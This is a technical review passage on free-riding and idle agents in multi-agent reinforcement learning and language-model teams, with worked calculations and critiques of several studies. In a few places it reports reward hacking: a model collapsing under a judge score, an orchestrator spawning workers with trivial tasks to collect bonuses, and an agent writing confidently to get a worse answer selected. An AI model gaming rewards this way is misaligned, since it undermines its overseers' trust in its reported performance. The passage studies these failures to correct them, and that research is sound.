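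Later work softened this conclusion. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written when Holmström shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics, cites Legros, Matsushima and Matthews. They showed that a team can often come close to the best effort without an outsider if its members depart slightly from that effort in ways that make a shirker easier to identify.

Kirstein and Cooter (2006), in *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams*, consider paying the full output to every worker. One person collects a fixed fee from each of the others, receives the output, and pays its full value to each of them, which gives them the right incentive to work. If a member of a team of four takes this role, that member receives every unit of output once and pays it out three times. It therefore loses two units for every unit it produces, so it does no work.

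The team reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agents' networks, so the program can give the same reward to two agents or two hundred without needing money to fund it.

### Two robots push an object

In an example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target. Moving it all the way takes a total force of, say, 12. The team's penalty is half the square of the missing force, and each robot has an additional penalty of half the square of its own force.

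If robot A pushes with force a and robot B with force b, A's payoff is

−½(12 − a − b)² − ½a².

It is highest when a = 12 − a − b, where A's force equals the force still missing. If both robots follow this rule, each pushes with a force of 4, a third of the target. If each receives only half of the team reward, its best force is half of the missing force, and each pushes with 3, a quarter of the target.

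With a force of 4 each, the missing force costs 8 and the robots' efforts cost 16, for a total of 24. With 3 each, the costs are 18 and 9, for a total of 27. No other pair of forces gives a lower total than 4 and 4, so the robots reach the best result even though neither takes the other's effort into account.

The reason applies to any team in which each agent's effort lowers only its own payoff. When one robot changes its force, the team reward and its own effort change, but the other robot's effort doesn't. Its payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as the team reward minus total effort. If an arrangement maximizes that difference, no agent can gain by changing its behavior alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Giving every agent a copy of the team reward therefore removes the conflict that Holmström found in firms.

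This calculation counts the team reward once and treats the private costs as real. By that measure, Robot B is right to rest, because its battery wear outweighs what a fetch adds to the team reward. B's idleness is a fault only if the reward undervalues a parcel or the private cost overstates the battery wear. In that case, the designer can lower the private cost, which, like the reward, is a number in the training program. The designer may not have that option when the agents belong to different owners, who each pay for their own agent's effort.

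### Equilibria that aren't the best

Training may still settle on a worse equilibrium. Suppose that one worker is enough to earn each agent a reward of 1, but working subtracts 0.4 from A's reward and only 0.1 from B's. If A happens to learn the job first, A gets 0.6 and would get 0 if it stopped. B gets 1 and would get 0.9 if it started working too. Neither gains by changing alone, although the team's total reward would be 0.3 higher if they swapped roles.

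The two robots needed to lift the crate could both stay idle even when effort carried no penalty. A private penalty of 0.4 for effort makes this worse, because a robot that tries alone now gets −0.4 instead of 0. Giving each agent a copy of the full reward doesn't help in either example, because each already receives all of it.

Qu and colleagues leave the rewards as they are and train each agent with a stand-in for its real partner. The stand-in is a separate policy that learns to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. The difference is again measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the penalty is divided by a number, τ, so a larger τ lets the stand-in slack off more. As the real partner learns, the stand-in has to follow it. Qu and colleagues call the resulting caution strategic risk aversion, because it concerns what other agents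 may do rather than chance events in the environment. Earlier methods that trained agents against an unrestricted adversary were often unstable and made the agents too cautious.

In the game where one worker is enough, we can calculate how far the stand-in departs from the partner. Suppose the real partner works in 90 percent of rounds. If the agent itself always works, the team gets its point whatever the partner does. The stand-in can't do any harm by resting, so it also works 90 percent of the time. If the agent always rests, it loses the whole point whenever its partner rests too, and the most harmful stand-in works with probability

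0.9e^(−τ) / (0.9e^(−τ) + 0.1).

This is 0.77 when τ is 1 and 0.55 when τ is 2. Working is better than resting when the partner works less than 60 percent of the time, so an idle agent gains by starting to work when τ is 2. The method only affects agents that depend on their partners, by making resting look risky to them.

### How much caution removes free-riding

Qu and colleagues prove a general result for two agents that have the same possible actions and costs, and a team reward that stays the same if they swap actions. No equilibrium can have a degree of free-riding greater than δ if

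τ > C/δ²,

where C depends on the game and on ε, a number that sets how much randomness the agents keep in their choices. As τ grows, it matters less and less what the real partner does. Each agent ends up preparing for the worst partner possible, which is the same problem for both agents. Because of the randomness, that problem has a single best answer, so both policies must lie close to it and therefore close to each other.

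The constant is

C = 2(ε ln n + v)k²/ε.

Here n is the number of actions, k is the difference between the highest and lowest private cost, and v is k plus the difference between the highest and lowest team reward. In the game with a cost of 0.4, n is 2, k is 0.4 and v is 1.4. Qu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, which makes C about 2.46. τ has to exceed 246 to rule out a cost difference above 0.1, which means one agent works 25 percentage points more often than the other.

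A much smaller τ than the theorem requires is enough in this game. Numerical solutions show that the free-riding equilibria disappear once τ reaches about 0.8. Below that value there are two, one for each possible worker, and at the threshold they merge with the equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. The theorem proves that enough caution always removes free-riding in such games, but it is not a useful guide to choosing τ.

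The theorem also applies when specialization is useful. In the earlier example, only one of two robots should enter the narrow aisle. If entering has a private cost and τ is large, both robots must enter about equally often, and they succeed in at most about half of the rounds, like two robots that share a network without labels.

More caution also makes the two robots with the object push harder. Qu and colleagues prove that in games of this type, the team reward rises with τ until the agents' problem no longer has a solution. They call this a free lunch because robustness usually reduces performance. The table compares three arrangements for a target of 12 and ignores the random variation in each robot's force. In the last arrangement, τ times ε is 1.

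| Arrangement | Force per robot | Cost of missing force | Cost of both efforts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reward each | 3 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Whole reward each | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Whole reward each, with caution | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23.0 | 25.9 |

Caution lowers each robot's combined penalty for the missing force and its own effort from 16 to 14.4. But it raises the whole team's penalty from 24 to 25.9, because both robots now put in more effort than the result is worth. Caution improves the team's total only if that total counts the team reward once for every robot that receives it.

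### The kitchen again, and a game of tag

In the kitchen, Qu and colleagues set τ to 10 and gave the new method as much practice as the old one. Both agents now carried onions. Even after subtracting the cost of the extra steps, these pairs earned more than pairs with a free-rider, so leaving one cook idle was not the best arrangement. They also did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. Free-riding persisted at small values of τ and disappeared at larger ones, where the method worked over a wide range. Simply making the agents' choices more random had helped in earlier work on the card game Hanabi, but in the kitchen it didn't produce agents that cooperated reliably with new partners.

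In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner among obstacles, and both receive a reward when either touches it. Qu and colleagues trained the runner beforehand, kept it fixed while the chasers learned, and report that ordinary training again produced chasers that resembled free-riders. But chasers aren't individually penalized for moving in this game, so one that hangs back avoids no penalty, and its behavior is better described as a learning failure.

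The ordinary chasers scored well with their own partners against the runner they had trained with, but their scores dropped sharply when either the partner or the runner was new. Chasers trained with a stand-in scored slightly lower in the familiar setting, and their scores barely changed in the new ones. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower training score to the structure of the game. Their proof that caution raises the team reward requires a reward that depends on the sum of the agents' efforts, and the efforts of two chasers trapping a runner don't simply add up.

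Players in Hanabi can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that train together often develop conventions for these hints that new partners don't understand. In a reduced version of the game, Qu and colleagues found that agents trained with a stand-in had a smaller drop in score when they played with new partners. Nobody saves effort in Hanabi by leaving the work to others, so poor results in cross-play can have causes other than free-riding.

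The four-player version also showed that the method doesn't need a separate adversary to stand in for each agent. All four players shared one policy, and the program used a single adversary and randomly varied which player it replaced.

### Two language models discuss a sum

The last experiment used small language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Two models answered problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Each wrote a solution, then twice read both models' solutions and revised its own. After training, Qu and colleagues paired models of different sizes and measured joint accuracy, the percentage of problems that both models got right.

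| Model sizes, in billions of parameters | Ordinary training | Training with a stand-in | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 3.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 | 7.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 19.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 3.2% |

Every combination improved, though mostly by only two to four percentage points. The researchers also paired each trained model with an untrained Llama model, from another family, and counted only the trained model's answers. Its accuracy was 1.8 to 14.5 percent higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary training. During training, the new method hardly changed how often a model was right before the discussion. Qu and colleagues conclude that the method improves how a model deals with its partner, not how well it calculates.

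It is much less clear that the method reduced free-riding here. There was no penalty for writing or thinking, so neither model gained by doing less, and each had to produce a solution before it saw its partner's. Joint accuracy doesn't show whether a model solved the problem or adopted its partner's answer, because both count as correct.

The results suggest that some models relied heavily on their partners. After training with a stand-in, the smallest model was right on 40.5 percent of problems when paired with the untrained Llama and at least 87.3 percent when paired with the largest model. The model with 3 billion parameters was right on 63.2 percent with Llama, but its joint accuracy with the largest model was only 73.2 percent. A weak model that follows a strong partner can apparently achieve higher joint accuracy than a better model that keeps its own wrong answers.

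## A planner and a solver in mathematics: how a training formula made one model lazy

Language models can also work as a team by taking turns. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a planner and a solver to answer mathematics problems together, with a reward that depended mainly on the final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues later found that the solver often wrote nothing or copied the planner. They attributed this to a division in the training formula and proposed a new method in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, a November 2025 preprint that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

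### One model in two roles

The planner breaks a problem into steps and comments on the results, and the solver does the calculations. One message from the planner and the solver's reply make up a turn. The planner decides when to stop, and the solver then gives the final answer. In the version with several turns, both agents use the same weights but different role prompts. So unlike the player in the maze, the solver can't be idle for lack of a skill that its teammate has.

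Wan and colleagues trained this version with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for that group of attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half of the attempts are right, a right one has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Every turn in an attempt receives the same shared advantage.

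Wan and colleagues had already seen idle agents. Accuracy on the training questions rose from about 55 to 70 percent, but the results depended heavily on the maximum reply length and number of turns. With some settings, the model repeated itself at length or produced empty replies after a few turns.

They also tested planners that took only one turn and could split the problem, reword it or pass it on with an empty plan. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon settled on the empty plan, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. One with 8 billion parameters adapted its choice to the difficulty of the problem. Dividing by the number of turns changes nothing when there is only one, so the small planner's preference for the empty plan must have had another cause.

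### A blank reply about ELLIPSE

Zhang and colleagues give the example of counting the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver sent a blank reply, the planner ended the conversation, and the solver gave 2,520 as the answer. In a pair trained with the new method, the planner asked which letters were repeated. The solver found both pairs and calculated the correct answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

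A competent reply would have raised the team's score and so the solver's own reward, so this is a learning failure by the one-line test. The solver gave up nothing of its own by writing, so it wasn't free-riding in the sense used here. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* groups free-riding and lazy agents together as one of five recurring failures in teams of language models.

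Zhang and colleagues found the laziness surprising because they expected acting in sequence to discourage it. The players in the maze moved at the same time, but here the agents take turns, so a blank gives the planner nothing to build on and any mistake carries over into later turns.

Taking turns can also encourage laziness. If the planner writes out a whole solution first, the solver can see that little is left to do. This resembles the either-suffices task. If the planner's solution is right 90 percent of the time, even a perfect solver raises the average reward by only 0.1.

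### Hiding a message to measure its influence

A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the next one. Zhang and colleagues blocked all attention to one message and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for the next message changed.

Suppose the planner is about to write either 1,260 or 2,520. With the solver's message visible, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and with the message hidden they are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

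0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

Hiding a blank message changes almost nothing, so its influence is close to zero. A copy of the planner's message also has little influence, because the original is still visible when the copy is hidden.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence, but after ReMA training, the solver had much less than the planner. Zhang and colleagues then changed both role prompts, telling the planner to leave the final calculation to the solver and the solver never to leave its reply blank. This narrowed the gap, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

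They also compared scores on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The untrained pair solved 75.0 percent, the ReMA pair 74.4 percent and the ReMA pair with the new prompts 75.6 percent. Such scores typically have a random error of about 2 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show that the idle solver lowered accuracy. The change in influence is better evidence that something went wrong in training.

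### Why a short conversation counts for more per turn

ReMA's training formula divides an attempt's advantage by T, its number of turns. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a precaution against favouring long conversations. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same division, so any bias it causes could affect systems beyond ReMA.

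Suppose the planner has sent its first message. If the solver replies with a blank, the planner wraps up and the conversation lasts two turns. If the solver works out a step, the conversation lasts six. The table shows the weight each turn receives.

| Final answer | Advantage | Weight per turn, 2 turns | Weight per turn, 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1/2 | +1/6 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1/2 | −1/6 |

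If both conversations end with the right answer, training reinforces the blank three times as heavily as the worked step. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let Z be a turn's update before it is divided by T. After the division, the turn in the short conversation has the larger update unless Z in the long conversation is at least T(long)/T(short) times as large. Here that ratio is 3.

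The explanation also requires lazy conversations to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues found that during the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies consistently had fewer turns on average. The planner decides when to stop, so it can shorten a conversation most directly by solving the whole problem itself. The solver's idleness may therefore be a side effect of rewarding a planner that does too much.

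### When the short conversation ends in a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues write that the bias also favours short conversations when both answers are wrong, because training penalizes the shorter one less. Their inequality implies the opposite. Under it, replies in shorter conversations get larger updates, and when the advantage is negative, a larger update lowers a reply's probability more. In the table, the blank reply in the short failure gets −1/2, while the worked step in the long failure gets −1/6.

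The paper's summary of earlier work on GRPO supports this. That work removed a similar division, by the number of tokens in an answer, because dividing this way favoured short right answers and unnecessarily long wrong ones.

This weakens the explanation considerably. Suppose a blank and a worked step are each followed by a right answer half the time. The blank gains 1/2 as often as it loses 1/2, and the worked step gains 1/6 as often as it loses 1/6, so both average zero. The division makes the updates for blanks larger and therefore noisier, but it does not make training consistently favor them.

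A preference can arise once the solver has seen the plan. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO compares every turn with the chance of success at the start of the conversation, not the chance at that turn. Suppose the chance is 50 percent at first, and a good plan raises it to 90 percent whatever the solver replies. Success then has an advantage of +1 and failure −1, so every reply has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

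Without the division, the blank and the worked step gain equally, and neither becomes more likely because their probabilities must add up to 1. With the division, the blank gains 0.4 and the worked step only 0.13, so the blank becomes more likely. After a bad plan that lowers the chance of success to 10 percent, the blank loses 0.4 and the worked step only 0.13, so the worked step becomes more likely.

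On these assumptions, the solver learns to stay silent after good plans and to keep working after bad ones, which is fairly sensible. For the division to make the solver lazy in general, there must also be some link between length and success. For example, if conversations with a blank last two turns when they end well and six when they end badly, and each happens half of the time, the blank gains

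½ × ½ − ½ × ⅙ ≈ 0.17

on average. Zhang and colleagues report how long the lazy conversations were, but not how often they ended in a right answer, so their data can't show whether this happened.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes another way length can affect training. Some programs calculate the baseline, which is the average reward, over all turns instead of over all attempts, so longer attempts count for more. If failed attempts are three times as long as successful ones, this multiplies positive advantages by √3, or about 1.7, and divides negative ones by the same factor. To remove the effect of length, a designer therefore has to check how the program calculates the baseline as well as how it weights each turn.

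### Three changes to the training

Zhang and colleagues first remove the division, so every turn receives the attempt's full advantage no matter how long the conversation is. They report that this reduces laziness but doesn't eliminate it.

The second change is a bonus for causal influence. During training, the program removes a message from the conversation and calculates how much the probability of the next message changes. A single attempt contains only one wording of an idea and one continuation, so the result may depend on chance. Generating many continuations for every message would take too much computing, so the program instead finds messages with almost the same meaning across the attempts and averages their influence.

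Zhang and colleagues call this measure Shapley-inspired. It differs from a real Shapley value because it averages over similar messages and looks at the effect on the next message instead of the score.

The printed formula also appears to have the wrong sign. It is the logarithm of the next message's probability without the earlier message, minus the logarithm of its probability with the earlier message. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the result is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −1.6, so the earlier message would lose credit even though it made the next one five times as likely. Both agents' influence rose during training with the new method, so the program probably used the opposite sign.

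The third change lets the solver write a marker that tells it to disregard its earlier replies and start again. Zhang and colleagues added this because conversations get longer when the solver contributes more, and its early mistakes can mislead it later. To judge whether a restart was useful, the program hides the earlier replies and checks how the probability of the final answer changes.

| Final answer | Becomes more likely when the earlier replies are hidden | Becomes less likely |
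|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with the old replies visible and 0.8 with them hidden. Hiding the old replies makes the right answer more likely, so the restart earns +1. The untrained model had difficulty producing restarts, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on example conversations in which another model, GPT-4o, had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

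The influence bonus and the restart reward each have a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the advantage based on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a score for each turn from a separate model that judges mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking, in which the model gets high scores without solving the problems. But their formula adds the score to the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, not to the advantage, and that alone could make training unstable.

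### Seven sets of problems

Zhang and colleagues tested models of three sizes on seven sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Parameters | Untrained pair | One agent trained with GRPO | ReMA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.63 | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

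At every model size, ReMA did better than the untrained pair but worse than a single trained agent, and the new method did best. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps, while training with the new method stayed stable. That kind of breakdown, and not only an idle solver, may have lowered ReMA's scores.

The averages give each problem set the same weight, although some sets are very small. AIME24, from a competition for strong school students, has 30 problems. The 7-billion-parameter ReMA pair solved four of them (13.33 percent), the single agent five, and the new method six (20.00 percent). On AMC23, which has 40 problems, ReMA solved 20 and the new method 25. The new method's seven extra problems across these two sets account for 2.7 of the 6.5 points between its average and ReMA's.

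The source of some of the ReMA scores is also unclear. Four of the seven scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, including the 74.4 on MATH500, match to two decimal places the scores that Wan and colleagues published for a different version of ReMA. In that version, the planner and solver had separate weights and each spoke only once, so dividing by the number of turns could not have had any effect. If Zhang and colleagues reused those scores, the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is not evidence of the division's effect. The comparison with the new method would also be uneven, because Wan and colleagues trained on a different set of problems.

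To find out what each change contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter pair, each without one of the changes.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Division by turns kept | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
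| No restart reward | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

Every version did worse than the full method on all four sets. On AIME24, the differences are only one or two problems. The drops are more convincing on OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, where scores fell by 4.5 points with the division, 7.0 without the influence bonus and 1.8 without the restart reward.

These results support the method as a whole, but they can't establish that the division made the solver lazy. They measure accuracy, not the solver's influence, and none of the versions is ReMA with only the division removed. Training that version and measuring how much the solver contributes would be a much more direct test.

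### Influence can come from bad work

A wrong message can still have a large influence. If the solver had confidently told the planner that ELLIPSE has only one repeated letter, the planner might have relied on that claim, and hiding it would then have changed the next message a great deal. The bonus for influence doesn't depend on whether the influence was helpful, so only the reward for the final answer discourages persuasive mistakes.

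A useful check can also have little influence. If the solver independently confirms a correct plan, and the planner would have finished the same way without the confirmation, hiding the solver's message changes almost nothing. But the same habit of checking could prevent a wrong answer when the planner makes a mistake.

In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the planner received a reward when several of the solver's answers agreed with one another, whether or not they were correct. The planner began writing detailed solutions, and the solver increasingly checked them. One phrase typical of checking became about 30 times as common in the solver's replies. The two had largely swapped roles, which could have been wrongly counted as laziness under a measure based on the solver doing the calculations.

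The rise in both agents' influence under the new method is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training directly rewarded influence. A better test would blank out the solver's replies on a large set of problems and count how many more answers were wrong. Like a difference reward, this would measure the solver's contribution to the score.

### A search agent that nobody called

The closest 2026 work studies related formulas but doesn't repeat the ReMA experiment. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams with a version of GRPO that gives each of an agent's messages the same weight however long the conversation is, but one team still ended up with an idle member.

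This team answered factual questions. A verifier decided whether the team needed more evidence, a search agent looked for it, and a third agent wrote the answer. When each role had its own 7-billion-parameter model, the search agent ended up idle because the verifier learned to stop calling it. The team's average accuracy was 28.0 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for a single trained agent.

Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to very large updates. Ordinary GRPO uses one average and one standard deviation for the whole team, although some agents mainly take part in harder conversations. They show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to

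(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the reward over all attempts, and μₖ and σₖ are the same figures for the messages of agent k.

Suppose the team succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, but only half of the search agent's messages belong to successful attempts. Then σ² is 0.09, σₖ² is 0.25 and (μₖ − μ)² is 0.16, so the factor is about 4.6. Feng and colleagues instead calculated a separate average and standard deviation for each agent, which reduces the factor to 1. The same team of agents then reached 43.8 percent.

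Only one of the four search teams trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed in this way. When the three roles shared one 7-billion-parameter model, the team reached 41.5 percent with the ordinary formula and 42.5 percent with the new one.

Feng and colleagues also trained pairs for mathematics, in which a solver proposed a solution and a verifier accepted it or asked for another attempt. With ordinary GRPO, these pairs scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than a single trained agent, whereas the ReMA pairs had scored lower than a single trained agent. This result fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion of the division, but the two studies also used different models, roles and training problems.

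## Language-model teams: paying by contribution, or training only the orchestrator

When a team of language models shares one reward, a worker that sends a blank reply gets the same credit as one that solves half the problem. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, responded by training only the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts. Other researchers train every agent but try to estimate how much each one contributed.

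### Workers that can't learn to be lazy

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Moonshot's method. The orchestrator can work on a task alone or create workers that run in parallel, each with its own instructions and memory. The workers are copies of earlier versions of the model, with fixed weights. The orchestrator treats their replies like search results or other outside information, and only the orchestrator learns from the final reward. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches, for one task.

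Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the workers: ambiguous credit and unstable training. Whether the final answer is right or wrong, some workers may have done well and others badly. Suppose one worker invents a fact, and the orchestrator notices and ignores it. If the final answer is right, a shared advantage would reinforce the invention along with everything else.

A frozen worker can't learn that habit or gradually fall silent as the solver in ReMA did. But it can't improve either, and it may still be idle if the orchestrator never calls it, as happened to the search agent in Feng and colleagues' team.

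### Too few workers, then too many

Moonshot uses the term serial collapse for an orchestrator that settles on doing everything itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orchestrator succeeds in 40 percent of tasks when it works alone. With workers it succeeds in only 30 percent at first, because it divides tasks badly, though with practice it would reach 60 percent. Training then discourages it from using workers before it has learned to use them well, just as it discouraged the weaker footballer from shooting.

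Moonshot therefore adds two terms to the reward:

reward = task result + λ₁ × (bonus for creating workers) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks completed).

The table continues the example, with the bonus for creating workers set to 1 whenever the orchestrator creates any and both added terms set to 0 when it works alone.

| What the orchestrator does | Success rate | Subtasks completed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
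| Works alone | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |
| Divides the task clumsily | 0.3 | 80% | 0.3 + λ₁ + 0.8λ₂ |
| Gives workers vague tasks, then works alone | 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 + λ₁ + 0.2λ₂ |
| Gives workers trivial tasks, then works alone | 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 + λ₁ + λ₂ |

If λ₂ is 0, any λ₁ above 0.1 gives a clumsy division a higher reward than working alone, but creating workers with vague tasks gets a higher reward still. Moonshot calls it spurious parallelism when the orchestrator creates many workers to collect the bonus without meaningfully dividing the task. The reward term for completed subtasks is meant to prevent this. In the example, a clumsy but real division gets a higher reward than the vague tasks once λ₂ is above about 0.17.

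Trivial tasks still earn the most, whatever the two weights are, because a worker can complete a useless subtask. To fix this, Moonshot gradually lowers both weights to zero during training, so that only the task result counts at the end. A practised division then earns 0.6, and everything else earns 0.4. This works only if the orchestrator has learned to divide tasks well by then. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for lowering the weights, or enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

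Moonshot also limits how long a task may take, measured in critical steps. For each stage of the work, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three workers take 12, 8 and 5, the stage counts as 13 critical steps, although the team takes 26 steps in total. Dividing the same work more evenly, into 9, 8 and 8, would reduce the count to 10. A fourth worker with nothing to do would leave it at 13, so the orchestrator neither gains nor loses by adding one. By contrast, the token penalty in *s³* lowers the team's reward for every unnecessary worker.

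Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 percent with workers and 60.6 percent alone on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts, workers raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of the gain on BrowseComp may come from the extra memory that separate workers provide. A single agent that cleared old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9, 3.5 points below the team. These results measure accuracy and speed, so they don't show how many workers were useful.

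### Paying only the agent whose answer is used

Ben-Gal and Tong train all the agents. In their mathematics teams, a router picks one answer to send out, and the training program grades only that answer. A simple alternative to sharing the reward is to give it only to the agent whose answer is picked, so that an agent that writes nothing useful gets no reward.

However, this also rewards an agent for getting its answer selected over a better one. Suppose agent 1 is right half the time, agent 2 is right 90 percent of the time, and the router tends to select confident writing. Agent 1 can raise its selection rate from 50 to 80 percent by writing confidently instead of plainly.

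| | Agent 1 writes plainly | Agent 1 writes confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's average reward | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Agent 2's average reward | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Team's average score | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Agent 1 gains 0.15 by writing confidently, but agent 2 loses 0.27, so the team loses 0.12. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias always arises this way. Training improves the agent's own expected reward, and the error is exactly the agent's effect on what its competitors would have earned. If the router ignores what the agents write, the bias disappears because no agent can affect another's chance of selection.

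In each of eight small simulated systems where the scores could be calculated exactly, rewarding only the selected agent led to a worse final result than the shared reward. On average, the team missed out on a further 14 percent of the possible improvement.

### Subtracting what the others would have scored

The shared reward has no such bias, but it is very noisy in a team like this. Suppose nine agents are each right half of the time, and the router picks one at random. If one agent's answer is right instead of wrong, the team's chance of success rises only from 0.44 to 0.56. By the rule used for the warehouse robots, detecting that difference takes about 160 rounds in which the agent is right and 160 in which it is wrong. A team twice the size needs four times as many rounds, because the effect of one answer halves and the noise stays the same.

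The difference reward subtracts what the other eight answers would have scored on their own. This removes the variation that comes from the others doing well in some rounds and badly in others. It adds no bias, because agent 1's answer doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

The program grades only the selected answer, so there are no scores for the others. Ben-Gal and Tong's estimator predicts whether each answer is right and corrects the prediction when the program grades that answer. If the router seldom picks an agent, the program rarely grades that agent's answers, so the estimator has to give each correction more weight. If the router picks an agent 2 percent of the time, the estimator may multiply a correction by 50.

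This made the estimate very noisy in teams of three. Early in training, updates based on it were 1.9 times as noisy as updates based on the shared reward, and the ratio rose to 15.4 once the router had become more confident in its choices. For the exact contribution, which requires grading every answer, the ratio was 0.37. Ben-Gal and Tong then designed a version of the estimate that avoids the large multipliers, which lowered the ratio to 0.73.

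A less noisy signal didn't help these teams learn. Over seven training runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.3 with the less noisy signal and 3.4 with the noisy estimate. All four of the researchers' predictions about training failed. One agent trained with the less noisy signal dropped from 54 to 22 percent accuracy in the second half of training and left out the line with the final answer in more than half of its replies. The decline began just after its largest update. An agent can evidently stop contributing even when its reward depends on its contribution.

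### A test with nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong expected a clearer benefit in larger teams, where the shared reward is noisier. They recorded their predictions before running a test with nine agents, each a language model with 3 billion parameters. Three agents stayed untrained. The other six filled two roles, with three identical copies in each.

The three copies in a role started with the same weights and instructions and received the same questions. One learned from the shared reward, one from a reward given only to the selected agent, and one from its estimated contribution. The copies worked in the same team, so its good or bad luck affected them equally. The router chose at random, which removed the bias caused by rewarding only the selected agent and kept the estimator's multipliers down to 9.

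Ben-Gal and Tong trained 21 teams at five learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The table gives the average change in an agent's own accuracy on 1,319 test problems, in percentage points. An agent counts as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than 5 points below where it started.

| Learning rate (millionths) | Shared reward | Selected agent only | Estimated contribution | Collapses, in the same order |
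|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0, 0 of 10 |
| 10 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0, 0 of 10 |
| 20 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1, 0 of 10 |
| 40 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3, 3 of 6 |
| 80 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6, 5 of 6 |

The main prediction concerned the three lowest learning rates, where the copy trained on its estimated contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. If the two signals were equally good, a result this strong would occur less than once in 10,000 tests (p = 0.000075). The best learning rate for the contribution signal was also twice the best rate for the shared reward. With each signal at its best rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 20 points.

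The evidence that it beats rewarding only the selected agent is weaker. It won 21 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.071) but did worse on average at the middle of the three test rates. Rewarding only the selected agent would be biased again with a router that reads the answers, so the random router probably made that method look better.

This is good evidence that a noisy shared reward can damage individual members of a team. But the agents answered separately and never saw one another's work, so none could slack off because a teammate had already solved the problem. The damage came from dilution, and the agents usually gave wrong answers rather than no answer.

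### Replaying the conversation with a different message

The value of a message depends on what the other agents do with it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, a method that measures this value by rerunning the conversation. C3 returns to the point just before a message, substitutes an alternative that the same agent might have written, and lets the team continue to a final answer.

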